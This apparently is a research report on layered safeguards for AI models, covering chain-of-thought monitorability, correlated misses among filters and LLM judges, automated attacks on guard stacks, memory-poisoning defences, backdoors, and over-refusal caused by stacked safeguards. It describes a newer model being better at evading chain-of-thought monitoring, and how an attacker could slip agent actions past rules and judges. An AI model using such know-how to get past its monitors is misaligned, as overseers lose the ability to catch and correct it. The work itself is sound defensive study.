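A monitor's measured accuracy applies to one pairing of monitor and model, and becomes unreliable if either changes. The two monitors on HarmBench read the same chains of thought but differed in accuracy. One monitor can also perform differently on two models for reasons unrelated to concealment. In one of OpenAI's coding tests, the monitor raised more false alarms about GPT-5.6 Sol because that model's honest reasoning mentioned temporary workarounds that looked suspicious.

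Developers therefore need to measure monitorability again after each training stage that could affect it, and once more on the version they release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI has also released much of its test suite and added results for several older models to their system cards, which makes successive models easier to compare. The decline has continued in at least some tests, where OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, according to the system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain capability limits until they can monitor models better, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought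 monitors, as The Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

The new measurement should use the settings the developer will deploy. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and the gap in monitorability was especially large, so a test at high effort would have overstated Astra's monitorability. Developers can sometimes run a smaller model at higher effort instead, which OpenAI found could match a larger model's capability and be easier to monitor, though this takes more compute.

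The test also needs enough confirmed cases of misconduct. If a monitor catches all of 30 known cases, its true miss rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Well-trained models seldom misbehave on their own, so testers usually have to instruct them to, as Yong and colleagues did with their side tasks. Instructed misconduct may be easier or harder for a monitor to catch than misconduct that arises without instruction.

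## Filters and monitors that miss the same cases

The *joint miss rate* of a stack of filters and monitors is the share of harmful cases that all of them fail to stop. Developers usually estimate it by multiplying the individual miss rates. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful cases, the estimate for the pair is 1%, and adding a third filter of the same quality lowers it to 0.1%.

Multiplying the miss rates of several filters to estimate their combined miss rate assumes that the cases one filter misses are no harder for the next filter than any other cases. This is Bliss independence applied to misses. Filters that check the same text separately cannot weaken one another, but they can miss many of the same cases, and multiplication then predicts far too few misses.

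### The exact rate for two filters

Let M₁ equal 1 when the first filter misses a harmful case and 0 when it stops it, and define M₂ in the same way for the second filter. Their averages are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both filters miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore,

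joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that multiplying the filters' miss rates assumes their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). The table shows how other correlations affect the combined miss rate of two equally good filters.

| Correlation ρ | Each filter misses 10% | Each filter misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
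| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 0.44% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation between a filter's misses and a monitor's raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when each misses fewer cases. If both miss a share p of harmful cases and their misses have correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p times the p² expected if the misses were independent. A correlation of 0.1 therefore nearly doubles the joint miss rate when each misses 10% of cases, but makes it about eleven times as high when each misses 1%. The correlation is also hard to detect at the 1% rate, because a test with 1,000 harmful cases would contain only about one joint miss.

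A second filter can still be worth having when its misses correlate with the first's, because it lowers the joint miss rate whenever it stops anything the first lets through. With three or more filters, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate, so a tester has to count the cases that all the filters miss.

### Shared difficulty and shared mechanism

Filters may miss the same cases because those cases are hard for any filter. Suppose 80% of harmful cases are easy and 20% are hard, and each of two filters misses 2% of the easy cases and 42% of the hard ones. Each filter misses 10% overall, so if their misses were independent across all cases, both would miss 1%. But if they are independent only within each group, both miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6%. The extra 2.6 percentage points are the variance of the miss rate across cases, and the correlation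 between the two filters' misses is 0.28. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing in 1985 that varying difficulty is enough to make independently developed versions of a program fail together.

The competing explanation for these shared misses is that the filters and monitors rely on the same mechanism. For example, two classifiers built from the same language model might both fail to recognise a command in an unusual encoding, even though a simple program could decode it, so the case is hard only for filters of that kind.

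The two explanations call for different remedies. A filter that works differently should catch cases that slip through a shared blind spot, but it may do little for cases that are hard for filters in general, which need a better filter or a human reviewer. Testers can distinguish the explanations by checking whether the filters still miss the same cases when all the cases are equally difficult. However, there is no independent measure of difficulty. Testers usually score it by how many other filters miss a case, and if those filters share the blind spot, the cases that fall into it will be scored as difficult.

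### Rules and model judges for agent actions

AI agents act through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, and some deployments check each action before it runs. Yang tested two kinds of check on 560 actions that should be blocked, such as leaking credentials or destroying data. The first kind was a set of 174 rules, each a pattern to search for in the text of the action. The second kind was a language model acting as a judge. Yang tested four of these, including three Claude models from Anthropic.

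In the next table, a case counts as caught if a check blocks it or refers it to a person. The last column gives the equivalent number of independent layers.

| Stack | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7.9 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Rules and Haiku | 7.9 | 9 | 1.94 |
| Haiku and Opus | 6.2 | 29 | 1.32 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.0 | 49 | 1.21 |
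| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 1.1 | 26 | 1.47 |

The rules miss 13.4% of the cases, and Opus misses 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same case 1.4% of the time, close to the actual rate of 1.3%. Haiku also misses 10.5%, so Haiku and Opus would both miss 1.1% of the cases if their misses were independent, but they both miss 5.2%. By the formula above, the correlation between misses is about 0.43 for Haiku and Opus and −0.02 for the rules and Opus.

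Of the 59 cases that Opus misses, Haiku also misses 29 (49%), nearly five times its overall miss rate. The rules miss only 7 of the 59 (12%), slightly below their overall rate. Adding Sonnet as a third judge catches only 3 of the 29 cases that both Haiku and Opus miss.

To calculate the equivalent number of layers, Yang asks how many independent filters of the same average quality would produce the observed joint miss rate. If g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, n such filters would jointly miss gⁿ of the cases, so

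n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For Haiku and Opus, this is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so a developer who runs both judges gets the protection of about 1.3 layers rather than two. The value is lowest when one judge misses only cases that the other also misses. That minimum is 1 for equally accurate judges and somewhat higher for unequal ones. For Opus and Sonnet it is 1.12, so their score of 1.21 means that Sonnet adds very little to Opus.

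Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang paired GPT-5.5 with a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections of test cases, counting only blocked actions as caught. The pair was equivalent to 1.26 layers, compared with 1.83 for the rules and the DeepSeek model.

The contrast between rules and judges is clear when all 560 cases are pooled, but the confidence intervals overlap within each of the three collections. A formal test also failed to establish that the rules and judges are independent, so the evidence supports only the claim that their misses showed no detectable correlation. All three collections came from Yang's earlier project, whose developers had adjusted the rules using two of them. Yang therefore ran a further test on 558 risky commands from another team. Every check missed most of these commands, and the pairs of rules and judges fell only about halfway between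 complete overlap and independence.

Nobody was trying to evade the checks in any of these tests. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them and then concentrate on fooling the judge.

### Why a more accurate filter can add nothing

Yang also measured how many missed cases each addition would catch if it joined a stack of three judges. The numbers below are totals over the four possible three-judge stacks, and only a block counts as a catch.

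| Addition | Misses when used alone | Extra cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra cloud-computing pack | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the average judge are about equally accurate on their own, but the rules catch almost four times as many of the remaining cases as the average judge does. The cloud pack reduces the rules' miss rate by a fifth but doesn't help the stack catch any more cases. With it, the rules caught 15 more cases in a collection of cloud and infrastructure actions, but all four judges had already caught all 15. The few other verdicts it changed were also on cases that no three-judge stack missed.

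The pack removed only the rules' easy misses. On the cloud collection, with referrals counted as catches, the rules and Sonnet jointly missed three cases both before and after the change. Because the rules now missed fewer cases overall, those three made up a larger share of their misses, and the correlation with Sonnet rose from 0.18 to 0.27. A team that judged the pack by its own accuracy would see a clear improvement even though the full stack's results had not changed. This result comes from one pack and fewer than 20 newly caught cases, so it does not show that new rules are usually wasted.

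Filters need low miss rates as well as low correlation between their misses. Even if two filters miss cases independently, one that misses half the cases lets through about half of what the other misses. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful cases in the cloud collection, which they were not designed for, compared with about 6% in each of the other two collections. The list of 50 patterns has a more severe form of the same weakness.

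The value of a layer can also depend on what happens to the cases it refers for human review. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they do not. The first figure applies if someone reliably reviews the referrals, and the second if nobody does. Five of the study's conclusions changed depending on whether referrals counted as catches. For example, GPT-5.5 looked far more accurate than the other judges when they did, but only slightly more accurate than Opus when they did not.

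### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

Yang estimated what share of the judges' excess joint misses came from shared difficulty, scoring each case's difficulty by how many other checks missed it. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which checks the score included and whether referrals counted as catches. They were higher when the score included only the other judges than when it also included the rules.

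One possible reason, and Yang's interpretation, is that the rules' misses contain little information about what language models find hard. Another is that a score based only on judges counts any blind spot they all share as difficulty. The available data fit both explanations.

A more direct test checked whether the judges miss the same cases because disguised commands fool all of them. If so, joint misses should be more common among disguised cases. They were less common, but some comparisons had three or fewer joint misses among disguised cases. This is evidence against disguise as the main cause, though other shared weaknesses could still explain the joint misses.

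### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied filters under attack. They surrounded Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, with seven safeguards:

- a filter for improbable text
- a filter for unusual tokens
- a guard model that classifies prompts and responses
- two probes that classify the model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
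- an aggregator that gives the model several slightly altered copies of a prompt and returns a response from the majority

An automated search then looked for ways past them on 100 harmful requests.

The two researchers argue that earlier work had confused three quantities, which need different experiments.

| Experiment | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Attack each safeguard separately and compare which requests succeed | Whether the same harmful requests can get past both, possibly in different wording |
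| Give both safeguards identical prompts | Whether both fail on the same input, as in the joint miss formula |
| Attack the assembled stack | What an attacker achieves against the deployed system |

Attacking two filters separately can show total overlap in the requests they miss, even if no single prompt gets past both. This happens when an attacker can get every request past each filter, but only with wording that the other filter always catches.

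When each safeguard faced its own attack, the correlations between pairs that excluded the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because correlations were about as high with no safeguards at all. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the search on the unprotected model, the requests that succeeded in one run correlated with those in another at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards exceeded this average by more than 0.026, which is much less than the variation between the repeat runs.

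The control shows that a high correlation can arise without any safeguards, because some requests are easier to get answered. But it doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because randomness in the search limits how strongly the results of even two attacks on the *same* safeguard correlate. Repeat attacks on single safeguards correlated at only 0.42 to 0.65, so two safeguards that miss exactly the same cases would be unlikely to correlate much above 0.62 in this experiment.

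The researchers tested all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their results had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with those of the model without safeguards. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. Most of the apparent overlap between these four comes from the underlying model's own responses to the prompts. A comparison of filters should therefore always include the model without them.

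A high block rate can be just as misleading. On a second model, Llama-2-7B, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway. Nearly the same prompts succeeded with the probe as without it (correlation 0.965).

The cause of the remaining overlap is unknown. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the undefended Vicuna model removed 71% of the average correlation between pairs without the guard, but the same adjustment removed only 34% on Llama-2. The safeguards might share a weakness because they all protect the same model. Some of the overlap could also come from using one benchmark for the requests and one automated grader for most of the responses. Testing the first explanation would require changing the underlying model while keeping the safeguards the same. In this study, the attack's success rate also changed with the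 model, so the comparison can't isolate the model's effect.

### Attacks on the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared the results of attacks on whole stacks with a prediction based on attacks against each safeguard separately. The prediction counts a request as successful only if it succeeded against every individual safeguard.

| Stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Attack on the whole stack | Strongest safeguard alone |
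|---|---|---|---|
| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The prediction was too optimistic for the six-safeguard stack and for all four pairs tested. The paper attributes the gap to interactions between the safeguards. The joint miss formula suggests that some of the gap has a simpler cause, randomness in the attack. The search succeeded on 74% of requests against the undefended model, and its repeat runs correlated at 0.62. Two runs would therefore both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%, of requests. That is 7 points below the success rate of either run, even with no safeguards to interact. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points.

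Overlap in the results of separate attacks poorly predicts what a stack of safeguards will stop. Stacking the six weaker safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 65% for the best of them to 57%, but none of the four pairs did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

The guard model provided nearly all of the full stack's protection, but its effectiveness depended on the attack. A second automated attack, which made about one-thirtieth as many attempts, got past the guard on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the first. It was much less successful than the first against every other safeguard. A joint miss rate measured with one attack may therefore be far too low for another.

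### How over-refusal accumulates

The costs of layers follow the opposite rule from the benefits. A harmful request succeeds only if every filter misses it, but a harmless request fails if any filter blocks it. If two filters wrongly block shares q₁ and q₂ of harmless requests, together they block

q₁ + q₂ − [q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))],

where ρ is now the correlation between their false alarms. Two independent filters that each block 10% of harmless requests together block 19%. With a correlation of 0.43, they block about 15%. The overlap that makes a second filter less useful against harm also makes it less costly. Seven independent filters with a false-alarm rate of 5% each would block 30% of harmless requests.

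Alotaibi and Ahmed counted how often a safeguard blocked a harmless prompt or the model refused it. They used 100 harmless prompts matched to their harmful ones and 400 from OR-Bench, an over-refusal test whose harder version appeared earlier.

| | Matched prompts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Worst single safeguard | 39% | 86% |
| Refused with at least one safeguard tested alone | 60% | 90% |
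| Prediction if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven safeguards together | 83% | 99.5% |

A developer who tested the safeguards one at a time and combined the lists of refused prompts would expect the stack to refuse 60% of the matched prompts. It refused 83%, including 23 prompts that the model had not refused under any single safeguard. Randomness in an attack can't explain this gap, because nobody was searching for harmless prompts that get refused, and the figure was the same in all three repeats.

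The 81% predicted by assuming independence is close to the stack's actual refusal rate only by coincidence, because the calculation counts the model's own refusals seven times, once in each safeguard's rate. If the same eight refusals occur in all seven rates and the safeguards otherwise refuse independently, the prediction falls to about 68%, well below the actual rate.

The extra refusals probably come from the two safeguards that change what the model does. One adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the other alters the prompt and takes a vote. The model may refuse a prompt under both changes that it would answer under either one alone. This interaction in the model's behaviour could not have been calculated from separate lists of each safeguard's refusals.

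The six safeguards added to the guard model more than tripled over-refusal and provided almost no extra protection. The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts. The full stack let through 2.3% of attacks and refused 83% of the harmless prompts. The difference in attacks is two attempts in 300, too few to distinguish from chance.

False-alarm rates also change with the kind of request and the testing set-up. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but at that setting it blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts. Yang found that a judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly blocked 6 of 379 harmless actions in one round of testing and 76 in another, which used different instructions and delivered the cases differently. A developer should therefore retest the full stack on its own traffic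 whenever a layer changes or training changes the reasoning that a monitor reads.

### A guard behind a refusal-trained model

A refusal-trained model is a safety layer, and a guard placed after it matters only for requests the model would have answered. If those are mostly hard cases, the guard will catch a smaller share of them than of harmful requests in general. In the example with easy and hard cases, a filter that misses 10% of all harmful cases misses 36% of those that got past the other layer.

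Zbib and colleagues crossed refusal training with a guard in Arabic-capable models, but their results do not follow this simple pattern. The guard lowered refusal of harmful prompts in four of the five trained models, and its effect on harmless prompts was just as inconsistent. The table shows how many percentage points the guard added to over-refusal.

| Model | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
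|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Fanar | −23.4 | +8.0 |
| Llama | +3.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 3B | +0.5 | −7.8 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.6 | −7.0 |

The guard's effect reversed most strongly in Fanar. Before training, the guard cut over-refusal from 28.8% to 5.4% and raised refusal of harmful prompts. After training, it still raised refusal of harmful prompts, by 3.7 points, but it also raised over-refusal by 8 points. In Llama and the two Qwen models, adding the guard after training lowered both over-refusal and refusal of harmful prompts.

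As with the harmful prompts, blocking alone cannot explain a fall in refusals. Zbib and colleagues also had people examine 44 responses that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts. Only 25 were harmful, and the others were partial refusals, safe redirections or confused answers. Estimating a joint miss rate for refusal training and a guard would require counting harmful responses in all four versions.

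### When one defence cuts off another

Layers can also fail for ordinary software reasons. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, studied four defences for an agent's long-term memory, which an attacker might try to fill with false information. Three of them check text before the agent stores it:

- one looks for suspicious phrases
- one checks where the text came from
- one asks a language model whether the text looks suspicious

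The fourth, a *reranker*, asks a language model whether to trust each memory when the agent retrieves it.

In the first version of the combined system, each defence wrapped the next. The reranker was written to access the stored memories directly, but another defence was in between, so it failed on every question. It had worked alone, so testing each defence separately could not have found the problem. Bhowmik fixed the fault before collecting the published results. The fault was easy to notice because it caused an error. If the reranker had silently returned no memories, it might have looked like a strict but working defence.

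After the fix, the overhead on harmless conversations was small and mostly additive. Checking text for suspicious content increased token use by 1.5% over the undefended agent, the reranker increased it by 3.0%, and all four defences together increased it by 4.5%. The combined system answered questions about as accurately as the version with only the language-model check on new text. Both seemed more accurate than the undefended agent, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit because blocking a piece of text changes which memories the agent forms afterwards. The defences rarely acted, so they had few opportunities to interact, and the study included no attacks.

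Accuracy also did not reflect all the harm from withholding memories. When used alone, the reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, there was no good reason to distrust 48, and 26 of those were relevant to the question. Withholding those 26 changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 3 cases. Missing memories may do more harm than this test suggests in applications that need complete records.

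In an earlier version of the software, the defence treated text or memory as safe if calls to the language model kept failing, a fault that could matter more during an attack. The check on new text and the reranker both depended on these calls, so one outage could have disabled both at once. Bhowmik changed the software to stop when a call fails, which prevents unchecked text from getting through but makes the agent unavailable until the model responds again.

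## Predicting conflicts without training every combination

Most conflicts between interventions cause no error message, unlike the fault in Bhowmik's memory defences, so a developer has to build and test the combination to find them. Seven interventions form 21 pairs. Testing every pair in its own 2×2 design takes 29 versions of the model: one with no intervention, seven with one and 21 with two. Training 32 models per version, enough to detect the modest interaction in the earlier example, takes 928 runs. A fractional factorial design uses each model to test many pairs and could cut the total to 128, which is still far too many for a large model.

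Even a rough prediction would help a developer choose which pairs to test. Suppose four of the 21 pairs conflict, and a method that takes little compute flags three of them along with three harmless pairs. The developer then tests six pairs instead of 21. The share of conflicts a method catches matters more than its overall accuracy, because a missed conflict goes into the deployed model, while a false alarm leads to one unnecessary experiment.

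Researchers have based predictions of conflicts on causes that several defences share, the stage at which each defence acts, and how a model represents behaviours internally.

### Overfitting and memorisation as shared causes

Drug companies can predict some interactions by checking whether two drugs depend on the same enzyme. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, looked for something similar in machine learning, mainly in classifiers. They proposed that overfitting and memorisation explain why a defence against one risk often changes a model's exposure to another. A model overfits when it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single training record:

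memorisation = P(correct label, record in training data) − P(correct label, record left out).

If a model labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time when the photograph was in its training data and 40% of the time when it was not, memorisation is 0.55.

*Adversarial training*, for example, trains a classifier on inputs with small alterations designed to cause mistakes. This makes the classifier more robust, but also makes its behaviour on training records easier to distinguish from its behaviour on new ones. An attacker can use that difference to work out whether a particular record was in the training data (*membership inference*).

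Duddu and colleagues call this an unintended interaction, but it is a side effect of one defence, and comparing two models, one with adversarial training and one without, is enough to measure it. It leads to an interaction between interventions only if a second defence depends on what the first one changed.

One method for predicting side effects that nobody had studied uses ten factors linked to overfitting or memorisation, such as the size of the training set and the number of parameters in the model. It records which factors rise or fall with each defence and each risk. If a shared factor changes in the same direction for a defence and a risk, the method predicts that the defence increases the risk. If the factor changes in opposite directions, the method predicts that the defence decreases the risk.

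One prediction was that group fairness training, which reduces differences in how a model treats demographic groups, would make it harder for attackers to reconstruct private records from the model's outputs. These attacks work better when outputs differ between groups. Records with many attributes are hard to reconstruct anyway, so the researchers expected a visible benefit only when records had few attributes. In their test, the attacker saw a model's predictions for confidential records and used a separate dataset to train a decoder to recover the records. They report that experiments confirmed this prediction and another about explanations of a model's decisions.

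Two correct predictions are limited evidence, since random guesses about direction would both be right one time in four. The researchers chose these two from 14 unstudied cases because they already had the code. The method also relies on the user's judgement when factors disagree. Of the six listed factors that adversarial training and membership inference share, four point to a lower risk and two to a higher one. The risk actually rises, but the method gives that answer only if the user decides that one of the two, the difference in behaviour between training records and new ones, outweighs the rest.

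The account applies only partly to language models. Its measure of memorisation needs a correct label for each record, which free text lacks, and Duddu and colleagues note that generative models can reproduce training text word for word even when they overfit little. Memorisation may still help explain side effects of data filtering or unlearning. But none of the ten factors covers whether a model declines harmful requests or writes down its reasoning, so they can't be used to predict how refusal training will affect a monitor.

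### Measuring side effects with Amulet

Testing a defence for many side effects used to require software from several incompatible libraries. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, surveyed 11 such libraries and found none that could measure how a defence against one risk affects another risk. Their Python library, Amulet, covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. A user trains a model with a defence, runs attacks for the other risks and compares the scores with those of an undefended model. Amulet makes these side effects easier to measure but does not predict them.

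Amulet's original datasets contain images and tables. To show that Amulet could handle language models, Waheed and colleagues added a text dataset and a version of Llama-3.2-3B with small trainable adapters. They used the model and dataset to study *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in training data to make a model give a chosen answer. One experiment tested a filter that deletes suspiciously unlikely words from the input. The other tested whether *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence, changes the model's vulnerability to the same backdoor.

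The language model in these experiments labels text and does not write replies. Amulet's eight risks do not include harmful compliance, over-refusal or evasion of monitors. Amulet's design would suit a similar library for language model pipelines, with a standard test for each of those outcomes. Developers would run these tests after adding any intervention.

### The stage at which a defence acts

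An older rule predicts that two defences will conflict if they act at the same stage (before, during or after training) and combine safely if they act at different stages. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) collects counterexamples to this rule, several from earlier experiments by Szyller and Asokan.

Some conflicts involve watermarks. To detect theft, a model's owner can add a white patch to some training images and give all of those images the same label. If a suspect model later assigns that label to new images with the patch, the owner has evidence that someone copied the original. The watermark is a backdoor, so adversarial training, which weakens backdoors, weakens it too. Differential privacy also weakens the watermark by stopping the model from memorising the unusual patched images. The owner adds the watermark before training,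 while the other two defences act during training, so the older rule wrongly predicts that the watermark will combine safely with them.

Duddu and colleagues therefore also ask what each defence changes and what it relies on:

1. If both defences act at the same stage, does the later one change the whole model or every training record? If so, predict a conflict, because it may override the earlier defence. If it changes only some records or outputs, or nothing, predict that the two are compatible.
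2. If they act at different stages, does the earlier defence rely on a weakness, as a watermark relies on a backdoor? If not, predict that they are compatible.
3. If it does, does the later defence remove that weakness, deliberately or as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict.

They checked both rules against eight pairs with published results and 30 pairs they tested themselves. They counted a pair as a conflict if either defence did worse in combination than alone on at least one of two image datasets.

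| | Older rule | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Published pairs: compatible pairs identified | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Published pairs: conflicts identified | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Published pairs: balanced accuracy | 40% | 90% |
| New pairs: compatible pairs identified | 16 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| New pairs: conflicts identified | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| New pairs: balanced accuracy | 36% | 81% |

Balanced accuracy gives compatible and conflicting pairs equal weight, so calling every pair compatible, regardless of the defences involved, would score 50%. The older rule scored lower than that. The 30 new pairs test the revised method better than the published results, which the researchers had used to design it. The method got 27 of the 30 right but missed three of the eight conflicts. Different settings later removed one of those three conflicts, which raised balanced accuracy to 86%.

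The successes are also less varied than they appear from the totals. All five conflicts the method caught were between a watermark and a defence against backdoors, so they are close to five versions of one conflict. Of the 22 compatible pairs, 12 were easy to get right because they included a defence that changes neither the model nor its data, such as an explanation of the model's decisions.

One missed conflict is more relevant to language models. Adversarial training raised accuracy on adversarially altered face images from 0% to 37%. Pruning the model afterwards to remove backdoors reduced that accuracy to 0% again. The method had predicted no conflict because adversarial training does not rely on a backdoor. Duddu and colleagues suspect the two defences depend on some of the same weights. If so, the method needs to check for overwritten changes between stages as well as within them.

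### Applying the stage method to a language model

All 30 tests used small image classifiers. The researchers left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, because both rules predict that these conflict and combining them would require changes to standard methods. They suggest training on one defence and then the other as possible future work. Developers of language models usually combine SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence like this, so the most relevant case remains untested.

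Applied literally, the method predicts a conflict whenever a later training stage changes the whole model. That prediction fits the erosion of refusals under DPO, but it is too broad to help a developer choose between stages. The method would also flag editing facts with MEMIT and unlearning with RMU, which Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined without difficulty. For two methods like these, it predicts a conflict in either order, so it cannot help a developer choose the order.

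The method can also miss conflicts with monitors. It checks whether a later defence removes something an earlier one relies on, but a monitor acts last and relies on what earlier training left in the model's reasoning. Persona training does not rely on a weakness, so the method would class it as compatible with a chain-of-thought monitor, but Yong and colleagues found that such training made their model much harder to monitor. For language models, it would be better to list what each intervention needs to work and then check whether any other intervention, earlier or later, removes it.

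That list still would not detect redundancy, such as the shared misses of Yang's model judges.

### Comparing behaviours inside a model

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which define a point in a space with that many dimensions. If two behaviours depend on the same directions in that space, an intervention on one might change the other.

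Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested this idea mainly on five categories of request that a model might refuse: harmful, deceptive or malicious, sexually explicit, copyright-infringing, and against platform policy. They gave a model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For each category, they kept the two directions along which these differences varied most. The two directions define a plane, which is a simple *low-rank subspace* (a flat region with far fewer dimensions than the space around it).

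*Principal angles* measure how closely two such planes align. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between the directions that remain, at right angles to the first pair. For two planes, the overlap score is

overlap = (cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂) / 2.

For example, suppose a ramp rises from a floor at 60°. The line where they meet lies in both planes, so θ₁ is 0°. Perpendicular to that line, the planes are 60° apart, so θ₂ is 60°. The overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. It would be 1 if the planes were identical and 0 if every direction in one were perpendicular to every direction in the other.

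All five categories end in the same choice between refusing and complying, which alone would make their planes look similar. Sharma and colleagues therefore removed the two directions most closely associated with that choice before calculating overlap. The remaining overlap averaged 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.67 in Llama-3-8B. Random planes in the same spaces overlap by about 0.0005.

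### Why overlap is not enough

To measure side effects, Sharma and colleagues deleted the part of the activations that lay in one category's plane and recorded the change in the *decision margin*,

log P(refuse) − log P(comply).

In Llama-3-8B, deleting a category's plane changed the margin by an average of 4.06 for that category and 3.71 for the others, which means the intervention was hardly targeted. Deleting random planes changed the margin by about 0.01, so the effect did not come merely from removing two dimensions.

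Overlap indicated which categories could affect each other, but it predicted the size of the effect poorly. Across pairs of categories and layers, the correlation between overlap and effect size was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, so overlap accounted for roughly 12% and 4% of the variation. Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern.

Overlap also cannot explain asymmetry, because the overlap of A with B always equals the overlap of B with A. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected harmful and sexually explicit requests, but deleting the planes for those categories had little effect on deceptive requests. Sharma and colleagues found that alignment with the model's decision directions helped explain this difference. Deleting a more closely aligned plane tended to affect other categories more, though strong effects occurred mainly when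 overlap was also high.

In a simplified case with single directions, deleting a direction at angle θ to the decision direction removes a share cos² θ of any signal along the decision direction. If A lies at 20° and B at 80°, deleting A removes 88% of that signal and disrupts the decision about every category, while deleting B removes 3% and barely changes the decision.

The finding is also less surprising because the researchers measured the effect on the decision itself. They removed the decision directions when they calculated overlap but left them in the planes they deleted, so deleting planes close to those directions would be expected to have large effects on the decision. A harder test would be to predict effects on a different kind of outcome, such as whether deleting a refusal plane makes the model less honest.

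Of the approaches here, this one has the most direct evidence from language models, covering six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Sharma and colleagues also saw broadly similar patterns with jailbreaks and sycophancy. The measurements need no training and take minutes to hours per model. However, the interventions were temporary deletions from a finished model, whereas refusal training and DPO change the weights and may create new directions. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, a known refusal direction did not clearly separate models that later lost refusals at different rates. For now, high overlap is a reason to test a pair early, but pairs with low overlap still need testing.

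### Reducing sycophancy to strengthen refusal

When two behaviours seem to share a cause, changing one may also improve the other. If a model sometimes complies with harmful requests because it is too eager to please, making it less sycophantic should strengthen its refusals. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this with three Qwen3.5 base models.

They first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into many individual features, to compare sycophantic and independent answers to the same questions. They picked the feature whose activity differed most between the two. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. In some runs, they added the sycophancy feature to the model's activations throughout training, which plays the same role as the request in inoculation prompting. They tested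 every model with the feature removed.

Sycophancy fell sharply compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, but refusal of plain harmful requests did not reliably improve. In the largest model, 35B-A3B, sycophancy fell by 53.5 percentage points and refusal rose by 1.7, or about five of the 296 requests. In the 2-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusal by 7.1. Subtracting the feature during training made the models more sycophantic but left refusal almost unchanged in the two larger ones. Adding random features could match the small gains in refusal, so those gains may have been unrelated to sycophancy.

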